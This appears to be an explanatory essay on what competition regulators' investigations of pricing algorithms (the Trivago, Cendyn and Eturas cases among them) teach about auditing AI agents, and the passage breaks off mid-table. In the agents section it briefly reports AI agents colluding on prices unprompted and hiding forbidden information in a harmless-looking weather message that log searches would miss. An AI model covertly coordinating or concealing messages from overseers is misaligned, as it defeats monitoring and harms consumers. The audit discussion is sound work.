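# What Competition Regulators' Algorithm Investigations Teach About Auditing AI Agents

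## Pricing algorithms, cartel law and the problem of behaviour nobody programmed

A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends prices from data such as demand, costs and rivals' prices. Airlines have used such software for decades, and online shops, hotels, landlords and petrol stations now use it too. Since about 2015, competition agencies, which enforce the law against cartels and abuses of market power, have had to find out what some of these systems do and whether the firms behind them broke the law. People who want to check AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, have a similar job but much less practice. They can learn from the agencies' cases, but to understand the methods they need to know what the law required the agencies to prove.

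### From fixed rules to trial and error

The simplest pricing algorithm is a rule that a person wrote, such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below cost". Online sellers can buy ready-made repricing tools that apply such rules. The main European reference on the subject is *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), a joint study by the French and German competition agencies, the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt. It cites a European Commission inquiry of 2015 and 2016, which found that 53% of online retailers tracked competitors' prices and that two thirds of those used software to do so. Of the retailers with tracking software, 78% then adjusted their own prices, often by hand. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note for competition officials, reviewed surveys from 2015 to 2021 and found that only a small proportion of firms let software update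 prices automatically.

A fixed rule changes the price whenever a rival's price changes, but the rule itself stays as written. In a self-learning algorithm, the rule changes with experience. Reinforcement learning, one family of these algorithms, works by trial and error. The program sets a price, records the profit, and revises its estimate of what each possible price earns in each situation. It usually picks the price with the best estimate, but occasionally picks one at random, because otherwise it might not discover that another price earns more. The developer chooses the goal, the range of prices and the amount of experimenting, but nobody writes the pricing strategy itself.

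With enough effort, an inspector can work out what a fixed rule will do by reading its code, but the code of a learning system mostly describes how it learns, and the strategy lies in numbers that build up during training. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt call algorithms whose strategy can be read from the code "descriptive" and the others "black-box". They also note that some systems train once and then stay fixed while others go on learning in use, so one of the latter inspected in March may price differently in June.

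### Why cartel law turns on an agreement

European Union law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition. An agreement requires a meeting of minds, but it need not be written down. The law also covers "concerted practices", a looser category where firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, through direct or indirect contact. Both require some kind of communication. American law has taken a similar approach for more than a century. As Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains, the idea is that banning secret deals between competitors should lead to fair prices.

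But competitors can also keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing, simply by reacting to each other's prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. Suppose two shops sell the same poster, which costs each of them £4. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop can charge only £10 or £8.

| Prices | Daily profit of shop A | Daily profit of shop B |
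|---|---|---|
| Both charge £10 | £300 | £300 |
| A charges £8, B charges £10 | £400 | £0 |
| Both charge £8 | £200 | £200 |

If the shops traded for a single day, both would charge £8, because £8 earns more whatever the other shop does. But they trade every day. Suppose the owner of shop A expects B to match any cut the next morning. Cutting the price to £8 would earn A an extra £100 today and cost it £100 on every later day, so from the third day on A would be worse off than if it had done nothing. A's owner therefore keeps the price at £10. B's owner reasons the same way, so both shops keep charging £10 although the two owners have never spoken.

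Software can strengthen the effect. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt describe a firm learning that its rival's program matches every price cut at once. In the example, if A cut its price, its profit would fall straight from £300 to £200 without the £400 day in between, so it would have no reason to cut. A "we match any price" rule can therefore keep prices up, even though it looks like fierce competition.

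Customers pay £200 a day more at the high price, whether the owners fixed it by telephone or watched each other's websites. Only the telephone call is illegal. European courts have held that firms keep the right to "adapt themselves intelligently" to what their competitors do. The distinction is practical, because a ban on reacting to competitors would also catch a shop that lowers its price to match a rival's. A court can order firms to end an agreement, but if there were no agreement, it would have to tell each shop what to charge.

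Some agencies can act against coordination without bringing a cartel case. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open a market investigation and impose remedies on a market where firms coordinate. According to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), it need not establish whether the firms reached a common understanding, or whether any understanding was tacit or explicit. In an ordinary cartel case, evidence of contact between firms is decisive, and agencies built their methods around finding it.

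### Three routes to the same high price

The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt distinguish three scenarios in which algorithms can be involved in collusion. They warn that the scenarios overlap in practice, but most later work has kept some version of them.

In one scenario, people form a cartel and use software to carry it out, which the law treats like any other cartel. Two online sellers of posters and frames, Trod and GBE, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace, and each set up its own repricing program to carry out the agreement. The CMA, which decided the case in 2016, proved the agreement mainly from emails. The software mattered chiefly for the fine, because automatic repricing made it harder for either seller to cheat on the other.

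Competitors who never talk to each other can also end up with aligned prices through a common supplier. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. The supplier may give every client the same pricing method, or it may use one client's data to help another, for instance by training a model on one client's confidential sales figures and then using it to advise a competitor. In the Eturas case, which reached the European Court of Justice, travel agencies shared an online booking system that limited the discounts they could offer. A client firm is liable if it directed the supplier, if it knew of the anti-competitive plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk.

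In the remaining scenario, each firm runs its own algorithm and the firms have no contact with each other, but their prices still align. The algorithm may be a price-matching rule like the one above, which reacts predictably because someone designed it to, or a learning system, which is given only a goal, such as profit, and may arrive at high prices in a way nobody designed. The CMA now lists these two cases separately, which gives it four categories.

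Experts disagree about how often separate algorithms align prices in real markets. In 2019 the French and German competition agencies called the discussion mainly hypothetical, although learning algorithms had already reached high prices in laboratory simulations. As of 2023, the OECD knew of no enforcement case about autonomous tacit collusion. The lack of cases is weak evidence that such collusion does not happen, because agencies seldom bring cases over conduct that the law may permit.

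Two legal questions remain open, and both will be familiar to anyone who works on AI agents. The first is what counts as communication between machines. A program might raise a price for a few minutes at night, when nobody is buying. This could be a signal to a rival's program or the random experimenting that reinforcement learning needs, and the price record looks the same either way. The second is who is liable for the result. Some lawyers would treat the algorithm like an employee, whose conduct normally binds the firm even if management knew nothing about it. Others would hold the firm liable only if it failed to take reasonable care over something it could foresee. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt did not settle on either view, but they concluded that firms have to think about compliance before they switch on a pricing algorithm.

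### How agencies find things out

Agencies have a few basic instruments, most of them older than pricing software. An information notice is a legally binding demand for documents, data or explanations. In an inspection, or "dawn raid", officials search a firm's records at its premises. In an interview, they question people, for example about who chose the software and what they wanted from it. A market study examines how a whole market works and is opened without accusing any firm. The European Commission's survey of online retailers was one.

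These instruments work best when someone has left a written record. They also have what the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt call a "chicken-and-egg" issue, because an agency must already know roughly how the algorithm works to ask for the right material. The two authorities suggest sending several requests in succession, each building on the last.

### Emergent behaviour, agents and audits

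Emergent behaviour is behaviour that no one specified and that arises from training or from interaction with other systems. Two learning algorithms that settle at £10 would be a simple example. An investigator could read every email at both firms and find only an instruction to maximise profit. The high price would come partly from what each program learned and partly from the presence of the other, so examining only one program might miss it.

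Today's AI models have the same feature on a far larger scale. They learn to accomplish tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and sometimes develop capabilities that their developers did not predict. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA warned of "agentic collusion", in which firms hand their pricing to autonomous agents whose interaction weakens competition. It also cites an experiment in which AI agents instructed not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. In 2019, the French and German agencies could only speculate about similar communication between machines.

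A general-purpose agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out many kinds of task with limited human supervision. Some definitions are stricter. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, required an agent to do most of its work without continuous instructions, pursue high-level goals, be able to change things on a computer, and cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. In practice, pursuing high-level goals meant making at least three tool calls in a row on its own. An airline's customer-service agent that can only look up tickets and issue refunds, an example from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), is domain-specific. A coding tool with access to files, the command line and the internet counts as general-purpose, whatever its maker calls it. Generality is a matter of degree, and *Defining AI Agents*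 (2026) describes a five-level scale for it, proposed by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

In an audit, someone other than a system's maker examines it against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a stricter version for leading AI developers, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims. Most outside assessments currently rely on public information and public products. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than its underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents they studied.

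AI agents are harder to audit than pricing algorithms, partly because their tasks are open-ended. A pricing algorithm does the same task repeatedly, so an examiner can at least list the kinds of input it will receive, whereas a general-purpose agent may book a flight and later rewrite a database. An agent's output is also harder to examine. An examiner can record prices every minute, plot them and compare them across firms, but an agent produces a string of emails, file changes, searches and payments that may be harmful as a whole even when each step looks harmless.

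Auditors of AI agents often have no agreed benchmark either. In the poster example, the competitive price is £8, so £10 is clearly too high. In real markets, economists have to estimate the competitive price and the firms' experts will dispute the estimate, but they are all arguing about the same quantity. By contrast, if a user tells an agent to "sort out" a complaint with a supplier, reasonable people may disagree about how hard the agent should push and what it may disclose. A small change in the wording of an instruction can also change the agent's behaviour. The CMA therefore tells firms that "a traditional algorithmic audit might not be enough" for pricing tools built on language models, and suggests stress-testing the prompts and writing in explicit constraints against collusion.

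There are five main views on how to police these systems: trace the people who choose and instruct them, inspect their internal workings, test how they behave, monitor outcomes across the market, or restrict their design so that less depends on an audit.

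## The case for tracing people, documents and data flows

Tracing people is the oldest of these approaches. Its supporters hold that investigators need to know who chose a pricing program, what those people wanted from it, whose data went in and who received the results, but seldom how the program calculates a price. The US Department of Justice, which can prosecute cartels as crimes, takes this position. Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, argued in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that collusion works much as it always has and only the tools change.

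Software gives investigators more evidence, according to Glad, who said the paper trail "multiplies". Two managers who fix a price over lunch may leave no record. If they coordinate through a pricing system, it stores each bid, and its logs hold every question they typed into an AI assistant and the time of every change to the settings. More people also know about the arrangement, because engineers built the tool, data scientists chose its inputs and account managers sold it to the competitors.

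The evidence has to show an agreement among competitors. American lawyers call an agreement among a supplier's clients the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. If there is a rim, the firms have fixed prices, which is illegal per se, meaning that the court does not consider the effects, and managers can go to prison for it. Otherwise there are only separate contracts with the supplier, and a court weighs their harms and benefits under the rule of reason. In Glad's view, a rim exists where competitors understood that their confidential data would help to set one another's prices and took part on that understanding.

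On 22 September 2026 he gave companies advice based on this argument. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that he told them to "know what data go in, where the outputs go", and whether a tool pools competitors' confidential information. He wanted them to record that review as they carried it out. In his view, it is not enough for a company to check its AI tools for privacy and security problems without also checking for competition problems.

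The department has a record of winning ordinary cartel cases. According to Glad, its strike force on public procurement has trained more than 47,000 agents and compliance staff to spot rigged bids, and its work has led to more than 85 convictions. He did not say how many of those cases involved pricing software. Another law firm commentary, A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*, notes that no court has yet tested the criminal law on pricing algorithms. A 2015 prosecution ended in a plea deal. The department later considered criminal charges over housing managers' use of pricing algorithms, the subject of the RealPage litigation, but brought a civil case.

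### Investigations that did not need the software

European agencies have finished more cases. In the case against the poster sellers Trod and GB Eye, the CMA relied on emails and considered the software mainly when setting the fine. Trod had to pay £163,371. GB Eye paid nothing because it had reported the cartel under the CMA's leniency policy, which rewards the first member of a cartel to confess. The American plea deal of 2015 also concerned posters on Amazon. In a French bid-rigging case, the papers that officials had seized were enough to prove the case, so the authority did not need to study the software.

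The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt divide the possible evidence into two groups. The first covers the algorithm's role, including its purpose, how the firm introduced and changed it, what data it received and what people did with its output. The second covers how the algorithm works. If people agreed on prices first and automated them later, evidence about the role is enough to establish an infringement. The two authorities still recommend learning something about how the algorithm works, since it may make a cartel more harmful or bring efficiencies that count in the firms' favour.

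After Air Berlin became insolvent in 2017, Lufthansa had a monopoly on some German domestic routes for a few months, and its ticket prices there rose by 25–30% on average. Lufthansa suggested that nobody had changed the pricing scheme by hand and that the algorithm had merely reacted to demand. The Bundeskartellamt looked into the increase and found that staff had set the parameters within which the software worked. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt write that it made no difference to the proceedings whether software or people had raised the fares.

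Authorship made no difference in the Bundeskartellamt's case because the authority was investigating a possible abuse of a dominant position. A dominant firm can break that law alone, just by charging too much, so an investigator can leave authorship aside. In a cartel case, the investigator has to connect several firms, usually through evidence of what people knew.

In the *Eturas* case, the administrator of a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies messaged them through the system's own mailbox in 2009 to announce a 3% cap on online discounts. The system then applied the cap, and an agency that wanted to give a larger discount had to take extra technical steps. None of this required the agencies to speak to each other.

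The European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that an agency which knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the plan to the authorities, or providing other evidence, such as that it regularly gave larger discounts. But neither the sending of the message nor the cap in the software proved that every agency had read it, so the court needed some other sign that a particular agency knew of the plan. An inspector who examined only the code would have found the cap but would not have known which agencies were liable.

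### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Unlike the Lithuanian authority, the hotel guests who brought two American lawsuits had no message to use as evidence. They asked judges to infer an agreement from the movement of data and the hotels' behaviour. Both suits, which concerned revenue-management software from Cendyn, reached the appeal courts at an early stage, when defendants ask for dismissal and judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so neither group of plaintiffs has proved anything yet.

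The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) concerned Las Vegas Strip hotels that had bought licences for Cendyn's pricing software one by one between 2004 and about 2014. Each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its prices and occupancy, and the software recommended room rates at least once a day. An optional "autopilot" mode sent the new rates straight into the hotel's booking system.

The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice. The trial judge found too little to support that claim, and the guests dropped it on appeal. They argued instead that the separate licences, taken together, pushed up prices. The Ninth Circuit judges rejected this argument. They compared Cendyn to a market research firm that sells reports to several hotels. The hotels all learn the same things about their customers and may raise their prices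 as a result, but each still wants to win guests from the others. Nothing in the licences stopped a hotel from charging less. In a footnote, the judges added that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, which the guests had not alleged. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

In July 2026 another appeal court, the Third Circuit, let a similar lawsuit about Atlantic City casino hotels continue in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The trial judge had dismissed the suit for lack of a rim. She noted that the hotels had adopted the software over 14 years and kept the final say on prices, and that the guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. But the appeal judges found allegations that the software processed each hotel's current, non-public data together with its rivals'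 data, and that every hotel knew this and knew that the others knew it.

The guests also argued that a casino hotel has a strong reason to fill its rooms even at low rates, because it earns most of its money from gambling. According to the complaint, the hotels' combined occupancy fell 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose about 22%. A hotel acting alone should have cut its rates to bring in gamblers. Keeping them high made sense only if it expected the others to do the same, and the Third Circuit judges wrote that they could think of no other explanation. Hard Rock, which opened only in 2018, was an exception, with no clear trend in its prices and occupancy that mostly rose over the period.

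| What the guests alleged | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences with Cendyn together restrained trade | The hotels agreed to follow Cendyn's prices |
| Use of confidential data | Each hotel supplied data; no claim that Cendyn used it to advise rivals | Cendyn used every hotel's data to advise all of them |
| What each hotel knew | Not at issue, since the guests had dropped the claim of an agreement | That its rivals supplied the same data and would not undercut it |
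| How often hotels accepted the price | 90% of the time, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90% of the time, according to Cendyn |
| Overriding a price | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission and were to use it only in extreme circumstances; Cendyn scored hotels on their overrides |
| Outcome | Dismissed | Allowed to proceed |

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rulings, concludes that the two courts applied compatible standards to different allegations. It identifies three differences: whether the plaintiffs claimed an agreement among the hotels, whether they alleged an exchange of confidential data, and how closely the hotels followed the software. The third difference is weaker than it seems, because the 90% figure appears in both complaints. High compliance can mean that hotels have agreed to follow the software, or only that they trust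 good advice. In Atlantic City, it became evidence of an agreement because it was combined with pooled data and mutual awareness, and because the software's rules discouraged hotels from departing from its recommendations. The extra steps required for a larger discount in *Eturas* had a similar effect.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, also warned the Third Circuit judges that they might outlaw ordinary business tools. It asked whether several petrol stations that use the same pricing formula in a spreadsheet have formed a cartel. The judges replied that a spreadsheet does not collect the stations' confidential information and use it to give them prices. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. If it would be wrong for "a guy named Bob" to gather every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell them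 all what to charge, it is probably wrong to have an algorithm do it.

On this reasoning, an investigator can learn most of what matters without studying the calculation. Contracts, manuals, sales presentations and access settings should show whose data helped to set whose prices, what clients had heard about this and how hard it was to refuse a recommendation. But the most important fact, whether the software pools clients' data, remains unsettled. Two groups of plaintiffs described related Cendyn products differently, and neither appeal court examined the software. The Third Circuit expressly made no finding about how it works, and thought it unreasonable to demand that detail from guests who had not yet seen Cendyn's internal documents. Because sales presentations may be inaccurate, someone will eventually have to check the software itself.

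Glad has also been careful with the ruling. In May, he cited the earlier dismissal as an example of a case without a rim. According to Morrison Foerster, he stressed in September that the reversal came at the first stage of a private lawsuit, whereas a prosecutor must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

### When there is no message to find

In all these cases, people had written or read something, or at least knew where their data went. The main objection to relying on such evidence is that self-learning systems may not leave any. The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt describe how learning algorithms could in principle arrive at a stable set of high prices by chance, without a manager proposing those prices or a supplier passing anything on.

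The OECD reported in 2023 that competition officials increasingly accept that they need to examine algorithms directly, and that the most effective techniques often require access to the algorithm and its data. It also reported that researchers still dispute how large a threat self-learning systems pose, and that the biggest danger seemed to be several competitors using one supplier's software. Tracing data works best in that situation. The objection to tracing is therefore weaker than it sounds for the cases known so far, but it becomes stronger as firms hand more decisions to systems that learn, especially since experiments have found AI agents colluding without being instructed to.

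Defenders of the traditional approach reply that the law can attribute a program's conduct to the firm that uses it. If so, an investigator need not find a guilty manager. Glad says intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to a system and rely on it. He would ask what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, not who wrote the code.

The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt compared two theories of when a firm is liable for what its algorithm does, and each requires different evidence. If the law treats the algorithm like an employee, investigators need to show what the program did and that the firm was using it. If the firm is liable only for what it could have foreseen, they also need the firm's test results, internal warnings and correspondence with the supplier, because these show what it could have expected.

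European law already has a rule for when a company is responsible for an outside adviser's conduct. In the *VM Remonts* case, three companies bid for a contract to supply food to schools in a Latvian town. An outside adviser who was working on one company's bid also prepared the other two, and used the first bid as a reference for their prices. The European Court of Justice held in 2016 that an employee's conduct counts as the company's own, but an independent adviser's does not automatically. As with a software supplier that competitors share, the company is liable if it directed the adviser, knowingly took part, or could have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk.

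An AI agent resembles both an employee and a contractor. A company that rents one from an outside developer has hired something like a contractor, but it also writes the agent's instructions, decides what the agent can access and can switch it off. That is more control than most firms have over their consultants, and a court could reasonably find that the company directed the agent. Even if the court did not, the company might still have to explain why it failed to foresee the outcome, which will become harder as reports of colluding agents accumulate.

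If liability depends on what a firm could have foreseen, the firm may choose not to run a test whose result it would have to keep on file. A court can reduce this incentive by asking what a careful firm would have found out. The employee approach avoids the problem because ignorance would be no defence, but it would also make firms liable for behaviour that no reasonable test could have revealed.

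Neither approach fully meets the objection. Attribution establishes whose conduct it was, but a cartel case also needs an agreement or a concerted practice. Suppose two hotels each use a learning program that watches the other's public prices, and both programs settle on a high rate. If a court treats each program exactly like an employee, it will have two employees who adapted to what they saw in the market, which the law permits. In *Gibson*, the hotels could ignore the recommendations, and the Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to an outside party. An agent with authority to set prices would raise that question directly.

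### What carries over to AI agents

Much of the documentary evidence has a counterpart in AI agents. The closest equivalent to a manager's instruction is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user's request. If a hotel's system prompt told its pricing agent to avoid price wars with nearby hotels, an investigator could use it much as the CMA used Trod's emails. Guests in Atlantic City relied on a similar statement from a former Cendyn executive, who had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Prompts change, so the investigator needs every version, with dates and the names of the people who edited them.

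Action logs are the agent's version of phone and bank records. A good log lists each search, message, file change and payment in order, so an auditor can reconstruct an incident. Glad assumes that such logs exist. But someone has to decide what to record and how long to keep it, and a company that deletes its logs after a week will have little to hand over a year later. Records of design decisions can fill some of the gaps. They include the goals the team trained the model on, the faults found in testing and who approved the release. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer took reasonable care will learn more from these records than from the model itself.

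Questions about data flows are harder to apply to AI agents. A pricing tool's data sources can fit on one page, but a general-purpose agent picks many of its sources while it works, so the auditor has to recover the list from the log afterwards. Data could also flow between competitors through the developer of the underlying model. Glad noted that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, according to their published terms. He thinks the model could become the hub of a cartel if two competitors feed it confidential figures and each knows that the other does so. The terms of service and account settings would show whether training on those figures was allowed, but an investigator would need technical tests to find out what the model had retained.

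Two agents may also behave alike without exchanging data, because both run on the same model. An investigator tracing the data would find two customers of one developer and nothing passing between them. Under the reasoning in *Gibson*, which allows competitors to take advice from the same source, this arrangement would be lawful. It could still worry an auditor, since a fault in the model would appear in every agent built on it.

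Another weakness of logs is that they record what an agent did but often leave the reason unclear. Investigators search emails for words like "price" and "agreed" because people who conspire tend to use them. Such a search would have missed the agents that hid sensitive information in a message about the weather, in the experiment the CMA cites. A company that runs thousands of agents may also produce more log entries in a day than a team could read in a year, so investigators need either a suspicion before they start or another program to read the logs.

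Insiders can supply that suspicion. Under the American leniency policy in place since 1993, the first company to report a cartel and cooperate can protect itself and its cooperating employees from conviction. Glad calls it the department's most productive tool against international cartels. A company that needs time to investigate can ask for a "marker", which holds its place in the queue. Companies now also race their own staff to report, because the department pays whistleblowers. In January 2026 it paid its first reward, $1 million, to a person whose information led to charges of bid-rigging in online auctions of used vehicles.

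Rewards of this kind should suit AI companies, where many engineers and testers see how a system behaves before the public does. But each may see only part of it. Morrison Foerster summarise Glad as saying that when engineers, salespeople, vendors and executives are all involved in a pricing arrangement, there may be no single employee who understands all of it. An agency might therefore need several informants to understand one system.

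Staff who speak to outsiders about a system also take a personal risk. In October 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

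Leniency itself is harder to apply to AI audits. It works because several firms share a secret and each fears that another will confess first. When a single developer conceals a bad test result, no other company can report it, so the only race to report is between the developer and its staff. Neither kind of race can reveal behaviour that nobody inside the company has noticed. Leniency also requires a serious penalty that firms want to avoid. Price-fixing carries prison sentences and large fines, but much of what an auditor might find in an AI agent, such as a habit of exceeding its permissions, is not a crime.

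## The case for reading the code and the data

An agency cannot settle every question from emails and contracts. For example, whether a comparison website puts the cheapest hotel room at the top depends on how its software ranks the offers, and the managers who approved the software may not know. Supporters of inspection argue that the agency must then obtain the code and the data and study them itself. Feiglin (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion and Scrutiny*, wrote that regulators who cannot inspect and test opaque algorithms are "severely restricted" in understanding how these may harm consumers. The best-documented inspection of this kind was in Australia and examined the hotel website Trivago.

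### Trivago and the best price

Trivago compares the prices that many booking sites charge for the same hotel. Its Australian television advertisements promised to help viewers "find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the website showed one offer, known in the case as the Top Position Offer, in large green type and a few others in smaller type. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee for every click on their offers and set that fee by bidding.

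The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces both competition and consumer law, suspected that these bids helped determine which offer appeared in green. It brought the case under consumer law, so it had to show that Trivago had misled people, but not that Trivago had made an agreement with a competitor.

According to the OECD, the ACCC's data scientists worked on the case throughout. They drafted the demands for the algorithm's inputs, outputs and source code, which the ACCC can compel a firm to hand over. Then they read the code line by line and ran simple statistics on the data. This work took a lot of staff time, but it persuaded the ACCC that it had a case, and the agency sued in August 2018.

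In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), each side hired a computer scientist, and the two experts agreed on how the algorithm worked. The judge explained that it calculated a score for every offer and put the offer with the highest score in the top position. The inputs included the room price, the booking site's bid, a "priority modifier" that scaled the bid up or down, and the hotel's past click rate. Free breakfast, free cancellation and other features of the offer were not inputs.

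The experts disagreed about which inputs mattered most, though both used data from four Australian cities on three dates. Mr Bajanov, for the ACCC, trained a separate machine-learning model to predict which offer would win and measured how much each input contributed to the prediction. Professor Parkes, for Trivago, took the company's actual formula, changed one input at a time and checked whether a different offer won.

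| Input | Importance in Bajanov's analysis | Importance in Parkes's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Room price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Bid per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Parkes explained the gap using the example of flats in his neighbourhood, which all cost about the same because nobody visits an overpriced one. Someone who analysed which flats were rented first would conclude that natural light matters and rent does not, although rent matters so much that every landlord has to match it. Hotel offers were similar. Many had nearly the same price, so the bid usually determined which one won, but an offer that was much more expensive than the rest would probably have lost.

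The experts accepted that each method was valid for its own question. Bajanov had explained the actual results, and Parkes had worked out what would have changed them. The judge found it unnecessary to choose between them, because the bid was a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures. The ACCC's chair, Rod Sims, went further in the press release *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, saying that the rankings were "based primarily" on what booking sites would pay, a statement that only Bajanov's method supports.

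Both experts also accepted that in 66.8% of listings, the algorithm's top offer was not the cheapest. The ACCC pointed out that this figure came from Trivago's own data. The OECD concluded from the case that a simple descriptive statistic can give a clear message even when experts disagree about how a complex algorithm works.

The figure makes the harm look larger than it was. The top offer was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings, and more than 10% above it in about one listing in nine. The count also included offers that Trivago had filtered out and never displayed. But Trivago had promised the best price, and its data showed that the top offer usually was not the cheapest.

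The ACCC could have calculated this percentage from the prices and the winning offers alone, without reading any code, but the code mattered for Trivago's defence. Parkes had searched the website and found that top offers which were not the cheapest tended to have better features, such as free breakfast. He inferred that booking sites bid more for better offers, so the bids the algorithm used partly reflected quality. The judge rejected this inference because the algorithm did not use these features directly and neither expert had seen how booking sites chose their bids.

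The priority modifier also depended heavily on a "landing page score" whose calculation neither expert could examine. Trivago had described the score as a measure of how well a booking site's page worked for users, but it called no employee to confirm this, and the judge refused to accept the description as proof.

He ruled against Trivago on 20 January 2020, and the company lost its appeal that November. In 2022 the Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay AUD 44.7 million in penalties within 60 days and barred it for five years from repeating the misleading claim about its top offers. The ACCC had sent its information request about four years earlier, in January 2018. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in four years.

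### Search results and shopping carts

The European Commission relied on a much larger body of data in its 2017 Google Shopping decision. It found that Google had placed its own price comparison service at the top of its search results and pushed rival services down. According to a summary that Feiglin quotes, rivals appeared on average on the fourth page.

The Commission analysed 5.2 terabytes of real search results, from around 1.7 billion queries. These could show where Google had placed each service, but not whether the placement mattered. To find that out, the Commission used experiments and surveys on how a result's visibility affects clicks, along with financial and traffic data. It also collected internal documents from Google and other companies and sent questionnaires to several hundred firms. The Commission's list of evidence, as reproduced by the OECD, does not mention source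 code. An agency with enough outputs can sometimes prove how a system treats people without knowing why it treats them that way.

The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt note that such large datasets may be hard to interpret unless the firm explains what each field means, how the tables fit together and how it cleaned the data.

Two cases about Amazon concerned how it ranks sellers for its "Buy Box". When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon selects one for the Buy Box, and that seller gets the sale if the customer just clicks to buy. The Italian competition authority examined whether Amazon favoured sellers who paid for its warehousing and delivery service. According to the OECD, the authority's 2021 decision describes a score that seems to have been a weighted sum of five variables, with the weights estimated from data.

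Suppose, with invented numbers, that a formula like that lowers a score by two points for every euro of the price and raises it by three if the seller uses the platform's own delivery service. A seller who uses another courier then has to charge €1.50 less to get the same score. An agency can state that advantage in euros and ask the platform to justify it.

The European Commission had similar concerns about the Buy Box. It closed its case in December 2022 after Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when selecting the winner and to show customers a second offer if it differed enough from the first. The OECD cites the Italian and European cases as examples of cases where an agency may be unable to assess the harm without understanding the algorithm. In both, the suspected harm came from one company's system, so the investigators knew which system to examine.

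### Why Turkey cleared Amazon's pricing tool

An inspection can also end in a firm's favour. In October 2023 the Turkish Competition Board opened a full investigation into three online marketplaces, Trendyol, Hepsiburada and Amazon Turkey, to find out whether the automatic pricing tools they offered sellers helped competing sellers to coordinate. *The Turkish Competition Board Clears Amazon Turkey*, an account by the law firm Gide, reports that officials inspected all three companies and obtained extensive data and internal documents.

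Trendyol and Hepsiburada ended their part of the case by offering commitments. Amazon withdrew its offer and defended the tool, although it decided to discontinue the tool in Turkey. The Board still continued the case and cleared Amazon on 18 April 2025. Lawyers discussed the Board's published reasons in 2026.

Gürkaynak, Gündüz and colleagues describe four types of rule that a seller could choose in the tool. A seller could match, beat or stay above either the Buy Box price or the lowest price on the platform. It could also match or undercut prices on other websites, or link its price to its own sales. The Board's economists found that the software applied these rules as written and did not learn from competitors' behaviour. They also studied price movements over time for selected products and sellers, and found no evidence of coordination.

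The Board added that sellers did not have to use the tool, could adjust their own rules and had no contact with one another through it. According to Süsoy Uygun, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Competition Law Bulletin*, very few sellers used the tool, and too few matched the Buy Box price to make prices rigid. The Board's decision was unanimous, although its own investigators had recommended a fine.

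The weakest of these reasons is that the tool followed rules and did not learn. In the poster example, a fixed rule to match any price cut was enough to remove the incentive to cut prices. Gide reports that the Board's economists also warned that "match" rules could make prices stickier and lead to coordination if more sellers adopted them and kept them in place. The tool was therefore harmless partly because few sellers used it, which nobody could have learned from its code. If Amazon had kept the tool and usage had grown, the Board would have had to review it again.

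### What code review can and cannot show

The OECD compared the main techniques for auditing an algorithm. The first two in the table need access to the system or the firm's cooperation, while outsiders can use the others.

| Technique | What an auditor can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | How the system works, what data it takes in and, for a learning system, what goal it pursues | Reveals little about how the program interacts with its surroundings |
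| Dynamic testing | What the system does with particular inputs | Nobody can try every input, and a slightly different one may give another result |
| Scraping web pages | What a site displays, in large quantities | A small change to the site can break the collecting program |
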